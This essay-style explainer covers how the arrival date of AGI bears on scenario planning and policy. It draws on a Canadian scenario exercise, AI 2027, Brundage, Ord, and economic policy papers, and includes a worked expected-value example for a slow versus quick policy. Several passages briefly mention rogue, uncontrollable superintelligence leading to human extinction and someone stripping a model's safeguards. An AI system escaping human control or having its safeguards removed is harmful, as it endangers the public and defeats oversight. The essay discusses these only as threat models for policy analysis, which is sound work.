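| Precarious precipice | Below AGI, but possibly one breakthrough away | Mostly | Many companies and countries | Falling behind rivals, or relying on AI too much |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more companies or states | War |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One company or state | Worldwide tyranny |
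| Rogue superintelligence | Superintelligence | No | Nobody | Human extinction |

The clearest comparison is between hypercompetition and hyperpower, which have the same date, capability and degree of human control and differ only in the number of actors. The main fear is war if there are several superintelligences and tyranny if there is one. Rogue superintelligence differs from hyperpower mainly in whether people can control the system. These comparisons illustrate how much could depend on who controls AI, even if everyone knew exactly when it would arrive.

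The exercise can't show whether the date matters, because it uses only one date. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the organisers could have chosen 2027 or 2035 instead, and that conceptually this would only have changed how likely each level of capability was. This assumes that the same capability would have the same effects in either year. Superintelligence is more likely in 2035 than in 2027, but it could also lead to a different outcome if governments used the extra years to prepare.

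The scenarios also mostly leave out institutions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list officials' ability to understand AI, political conditions and the rate of adoption among the "other variables" that the scenarios omit or take for granted. They do argue that even established democracies may lack strong enough checks on whoever controls a superintelligence. They suggest that an international body might be safer if its members included rival military powers, each able to retaliate against an attempt to seize control. But the organisers didn't run the same scenario with and without such a body.

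They also skipped AGI because they expected it to lead very quickly to superintelligence, so no scenario covers a slow takeoff in which society lives with AGI for ten years. They paired the weaker systems only with reliable human control, partly because weaker systems should be easier to control. This is reasonable for an exercise about neglected dangers, but it means that capability and controllability tend to change together across the scenarios.

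Participants' reactions show how much a scenario's outcome can depend on who imagines it. In the group that considered a superintelligence under American control, some thought it might solve every major problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will. Participants also feared a nuclear strike by a country trying to stop the United States before its lead became too large. The group that considered Chinese control identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". A workshop in Beijing might have reached the opposite conclusions from the same assumptions.

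### What the workshop recommended

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend two kinds of policy. "No regrets" policies should help in most or all of the scenarios. They include stronger cyber defences, support for displaced workers, protection for whistleblowers, better detection of new diseases, and stores of essential knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. "Necessary bets" would help mainly in one scenario. Examples are a new system for distributing income if most jobs disappear, and an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence.

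Governments would normally adopt the first kind and keep the second ready. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that could be too slow, because AGI or superintelligence might be only one or two years away. They recommend starting work on both as soon as possible, and argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make having no plan irresponsible.

They consider the costs relatively modest but don't estimate them. Some of the bets also conflict. For a stall, they suggest removing regulations that hold back AI adoption, but for the precarious precipice, they suggest international limits on automation, if these prove necessary. A government can prepare for both scenarios, but it can't fully carry out both policies at once.

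### Why a convincing story is weak evidence

A scenario can refute the claim that nobody can imagine how something would happen. *AI 2027* describes a route from a company's research computers to human extinction, so critics can challenge specific steps. Scenarios can also reveal gaps in a plan. For example, a committee might have the power to stop a dangerous system but no independent way to examine it.

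A scenario can be internally consistent but impossible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider controllable superintelligence highly unlikely by 2030, but they included it in two scenarios because some companies and governments are aiming for it. These scenarios are useful for examining what would follow, but they aren't evidence that such control is likely.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. The decentralised mayhem scenario requires the training run to succeed, a rival to catch up and release its model within months, someone to remove the safeguards, and governments to ignore the warnings. If each of these had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. Similar chaos could arise in other ways, so its total probability would be higher, but it can't be estimated from this scenario.

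Counting how many scenarios end a certain way doesn't show how likely that ending is, because neither group drew its scenarios at random from the possible futures. Most of the Canadian scenarios contain a danger to the whole world because the organisers deliberately favoured extreme cases that governments had neglected. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly to be diverse and thought-provoking.

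Scenarios are weaker still as evidence about causes, because the writer supplies both the cause and the effect. When the committee in *AI 2027* votes to slow down and humanity survives, the link between the vote and the survival is the authors' judgement. In Korinek and Suh's economic scenarios, equations connect the assumptions to the results. The equations may be wrong, but a reader can change one number and recalculate to see what each assumption contributes.

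Several of Sarma and colleagues' criticisms of AGI forecasting also apply to scenarios built on forecasts. Small teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Forecasters and AI companies also share friends, colleagues and incentives, so many of them may make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues recommend "red teams" to look for weak assumptions and write scenarios in which a leading forecast fails.

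They also warn that predictions can change what happens. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, then became a target the industry planned around. A widely read story about a race with China could persuade governments to race, or frighten them into an agreement. In either case, comparing the story with later events would be a poor test of how well its authors understood the world.

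There is some evidence that people's decisions depend on when they expect AGI to arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The wargames don't show whether that advice would have worked, or whether more time would have led to better advice.

### A better set of scenarios

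Separating the effect of AGI's arrival date from the effect of institutions would take at least four scenarios. The table shows how close existing work comes to providing them.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI in 2028** | Close to the race ending of *AI 2027* | Only a partial match: the slowdown ending has a better decision, but the same institutions |
| **AGI in 2040** | Missing from *AI 2027* and the Canadian exercise | Missing from *AI 2027* and the Canadian exercise |

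*Plateau* ends in 2029 and the AI stall is set in 2030, long before anyone builds AGI, so neither belongs in the bottom row. Both describe a society with more time to prepare, but not how it copes when AGI arrives.

The writers would have to define strong institutions by measures in force on the day AGI arrives. For example, outside evaluators could have the power to stop a company from using a dangerous system, several public bodies could have their own access to advanced AI, and citizens could own a share of AI profits. Under weak institutions, none of these measures would exist. All four stories would use the same definition of AGI, takeoff speed, number of leading companies and technical difficulty of controlling AI.

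Keeping those conditions fixed would make some of the scenarios less realistic. A world that reaches AGI in 2040 would probably have different leading companies, and perhaps a slower takeoff, than one that reaches it in 2028. But if the writers let all of this change, they couldn't tell what effect the date itself had. They could add more realistic versions after the basic four.

Scenarios in which AGI arrives late need to describe the years before it, since AI progress could stall until the late 2030s or weaker systems could erode people's influence well before AGI. Writing both versions would be better than treating "AGI in 2040" as a single future.

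Several teams should write each story independently, so that one author's imagination doesn't determine the result. Forecasters could then estimate the chance of the same few outcomes for each story, such as fewer than 20 people gaining control of most of the world's resources. This would follow Sarma and colleagues' advice to ask conditional questions, since a government that knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can learn little from this about whether its own actions would change that chance.

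Comparing the forecasts for 2028 and 2040 under the same institutions would show how much the forecasters think the date matters directly, and comparing weak and strong institutions at the same date would show how much they think institutions matter. The forecasters would also have to be asked separately how likely strong institutions are by each date, because holding institutions fixed leaves out any benefit from having more years to improve them.

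The answers would still be judgements about events nobody has seen, but it would be easier to tell where forecasters disagree. Two forecasters might agree on all four stories and differ only on whether governments would use twelve more years to pass the necessary laws. The record of past legislation is at least some evidence on that question.

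## Whether plans should depend on the date

Even if AGI's arrival date greatly affects how people fare, it may not change what anyone should do now. For example, a government with no engineers able to test AI systems should start hiring them this year whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2045.

### The case that good plans rarely depend on the date

In *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that most good actions are the same across any reasonable range of dates. He listed things people should do as quickly as possible regardless of the date, including assessing the risks of AI systems more rigorously, getting rival developers to coordinate, bringing competent people into companies and governments, and starting serious regulation. Many of these would also help with AI systems that already exist.

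He also doubted that better forecasts would help much. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. Their forecast was right, but it didn't prepare them very well, because they still had to examine each system, coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

Brundage made an exception for extreme differences, such as AGI arriving in one year rather than a hundred. That exception applies to more of the debate now than it did in 2022, since some forecasters expect AGI before 2028 and others after 2050.

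Readers of Brundage's post raised two objections. The first was that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years doubles the value of a project that is useful only in that case. The second was that a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its value for someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away, assuming AGI makes it useless. Brundage accepted that funding a preferred AI company could depend more on timelines than the policies he had listed do.

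He later changed his mind about the value of forecasting, mainly because he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. He gave the example of the many warnings about pandemics before COVID-19.

In December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, Brundage told readers of *Time's Up for AI Policy* to help within months rather than plan for an impact several years away. He wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, far more AI expertise in government, and better safety practices at companies. These aims were close to his aims in 2022, but the nearer date had changed his priorities more. He now put security against the theft of AI models first, and saw no time for "10,000 more papers and 100 more blue-ribbon commissions".

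### Slow routes when AGI may come soon

National legislation is slow because a legislature has to take up the problem, agree on a text and set up an agency to enforce it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might therefore prefer to work on the AI companies' own safety rules, which a few executives can change in a week.

This argument is partly reasonable, but it assumes that laws always take years. Governments held up several AI products in 2026 using powers they already had. The argument also leaves out the chance that AGI arrives later than forecast. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 also sees a 40 per cent chance that it arrives later, and in that case a law that took six years could be very valuable.

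It is easier for one person to plan for a single date than for several, and this may do no harm if other people plan for different dates. It is a worse approach for a government or a large charity, which can pay for both quick and slow work.

### Planning for a spread of dates

Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that nearly everyone should hold "broad timelines". One of his examples is a forecast Kokotajlo made in early 2026 for when AI would be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

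Ord's own median forecast for "transformative AI" is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines the term as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord thinks policymakers are likely to misuse the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. A minister who hears that it could come in 3 years or 30 may choose the date that suits current policy. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Another minister may wait for the experts to agree, but they probably won't until AGI is almost here, and by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

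Ord recommends that society hedge against an early arrival by putting more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. For example, if the chance of an early arrival is 25 per cent, and an hour of work does three times as much good in that case as in the other, the two cases deserve equal effort. The factor of three is invented for illustration. Forethought compared 2027, 2035 and 2045, and the middle date came out best, which is a reason not to assume that early arrival always makes work more valuable.

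Ord thinks governments and universities hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk may instead neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He once decided against writing another book because AGI seemed too close. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI before then. The book would therefore keep 80 per cent of its value.

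That estimate is a little high, since a book's influence doesn't all come in its fifth year. If the influence were spread evenly over the following ten years, and the yearly chance of transformative AI stayed the same, the book would keep about 65 per cent of its value. That loss is still modest for a project that may be several times better than the alternatives.

Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. His examples of slow projects include his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that has since attracted more than 10,000 members. Both paid off, so they show that slow projects can do a lot of good, but not how often they do.

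A late arrival also affects which slow projects are worth starting, and Ord favours those that don't depend on who runs companies and governments today. He also worries that if a warning names a year and that year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the people who gave it. This is a problem for Brundage, who hopes to make policymakers feel urgency. His own deadline for American regulation passed without a comprehensive law, and people may stop listening after enough missed deadlines. A warning that there is a one in five chance of AGI within five years is less dramatic, but it wouldn't be proved wrong if AGI took longer.

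### A policy that takes eight years

An invented example shows how to compare a slow policy with a quick one. A government is considering a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the profits to citizens. Passing the law, setting up the fund and buying enough shares would take eight years, so a fund begun in January 2027 would be ready in January 2035. The fund is worth 100 points if it is ready before AGI arrives and nothing otherwise. The alternative is a system of emergency cash payments, which takes two years to build and is worth 40 points.

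The government could also build the fund in stages. A small version would open in January 2029 and be worth 30 points. The full version would open in January 2036, a year later than in the original plan, and be worth 95 points.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Fund | Cash payments | Staged fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 2037 | 35% | 100 | 40 | 95 |
| 2050 | 25% | 100 | 40 | 95 |
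| **Expected value** | | **60** | **40** | **69** |
| *Expected value if others might act anyway* | | *25* | *26* | *36* |

A government that planned only for the most likely date, 2030, would choose the cash payments, while one that planned only for the median date, 2037, would choose the original fund. The staged fund is best for a government that takes all three dates into account.

If the government waited until the end of 2030 to see whether AGI had arrived, the fund's expected value today would be 25 points instead of 60. A fund begun then would be ready around the end of 2038, so it would help only if AGI came in 2050.

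The last row of the table allows for the possibility that somebody else would have built the same thing later. Ord points out that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be, which favours work that produces results early. Suppose the chance that nobody else would have acted in time is 100 per cent if AGI arrives in 2030, 50 per cent if it arrives in 2037 and 30 per cent if it arrives in 2050. The value of the original fund then drops from 60 to 25 points, just below the cash payments. This is proportionally a larger drop than the one caused by the risk of finishing too late, which reduced the fund's value from 100 to 60.

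Real forecasts can also lead to different choices. Ord converts Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into American presidential terms: a 28 per cent chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. The chance that AGI does not arrive before 2035 is then between 24 and 37 per cent, so the original fund is worth 24 to 37 points. The cash payments are worth about 29, because there is a 28 per cent chance that AGI arrives before they are ready. With Ord's median of 2038, the fund is worth more than 50 points and the cash payments at most 40.

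A very early date therefore helps the quick policy less than it seems, since neither policy would be ready in time. The choice depends mainly on how likely AGI is to arrive after the quick policy is ready but before the slow one is. The staged fund does better than either under Kokotajlo's odds, at 37 to 46 points, but many projects can't be split into stages, such as a treaty that may be worth nothing if only half of it is completed.

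### How often a plan should change

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that people focus far too much on forecasts, and that a plan that changes with every new model or forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. They describe people who drop a good project because it would not reach its full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. These people seem to assume that only work finished by the median forecast date for AGI counts, although the project could do some good before then and a great deal if AGI came later.

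The example supports part of this view. If the chance of AGI in 2030 rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the original fund would still be worth 50 points, compared with 40 for the cash payments. The cash payments would become the better choice only if the chance rose above 60 per cent, so most new forecasts should not change the government's decision. There is even less reason to switch once a project is under way. After five years of work the fund needs only three more, so a forecast that would have ruled out starting it might not justify abandoning it.

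A good plan can change often. A town near a volcano should respond to each day's readings if it only has to close a road. Reacting to new forecasts is a mistake mainly when changing the plan is expensive and the new information is poor. Forecasts of AGI are often poor, and replacing an eight-year programme is expensive.

The value of a pause depends on when AGI arrives, though the campaigners present a pause as a policy that works whatever the date. Their request doesn't have to change when a new model appears. But if AGI were forty years away, researchers might learn little from a pause today, and the world would lose whatever ordinary benefits better AI would have brought.

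### Economic policies for uncertain disruption

Economists have begun to look for policies that would work across many possible futures. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, assess eleven ways for societies to manage disruption from advanced AI. They use four criteria:

- **Agency and democratic empowerment:** what the policy does for people's control over their own lives and their government.
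- **Welfare and resilience:** how well it protects living standards.
- **Feasibility and implementation:** whether a government could adopt it and make it work.
- **Durability across scenarios:** whether it would remain useful under different economic effects of AI.

Durability is the criterion most relevant to when AGI arrives. It can conflict with feasibility, because a policy designed for a world with hardly any jobs may be impossible to pass while most people are still employed.

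A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures across scenarios ranging from a mild shock to a world without human work. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent system evaluated the measures, so the result is a structured opinion that no one has tested against experience.

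Under a negative income tax, the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. Suppose it pays half the gap between a person's income and $20,000. Someone who earns $12,000 receives $4,000, and someone who earns nothing receives $10,000. The scheme costs little if AI destroys few jobs, and payments rise without a new law if it destroys many, so legislators don't have to predict when job losses will come.

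Paying for it is harder. Imagine 100 workers who each earn $30,000 and pay a fifth of that in tax, which raises $600,000. If half of them lose all their earnings, the tax raises only $300,000, while the payments cost $500,000. The rule for who gets what works at any level of disruption, but if disruption became severe, a government would need another source of revenue, such as a tax on capital.

A plan that holds up under different levels of disruption won't necessarily hold up under different AGI arrival dates. It could suit both a mild shock and a world without work, but take so long to set up that it wouldn't be ready if AGI arrived early.

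Jacobs and Imas work for Google DeepMind, which is developing advanced AI and has a financial interest in how governments tax and regulate it. But some economists outside the AI companies support their general approach. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) analyse long-term scenarios with different mixes of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share of income. They also conclude that policies that work across scenarios would be especially valuable.

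### Acting on signs instead of dates

Governments can prepare some policies now and use them only when particular changes occur. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends faster monitoring of the labour market and emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect once job losses pass a threshold. The recommendation comes from 26 tabletop games held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and researchers responded to imaginary crises. Players in nearly every game feared that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. Their fears are informed guesses, but the proposal doesn't depend on them being right, because the money is spent only if job losses pass the threshold.

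Other proposals follow the same principle. Anthropic separates ideas that would suit nearly any scenario from those that depend on the speed and scale of disruption. Its 2026 paper *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* links measures to levels of severity. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* proposes policies that governments can start now and speed up if jobs disappear quickly.

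A threshold works only if the response takes less time than the warning allows. If job losses become visible a year before they become severe, a government can wait until then to send cash payments, provided the payment system already exists. But if a fund takes eight years to build, the government has to start it based on a forecast, however uncertain.

Unemployment figures would also give no warning of a cyberattack, or of the point of no return that Kokotajlo describes. And if Drago and Laine are right about the intelligence curse, legislators should approve the emergency powers well before the job losses begin.
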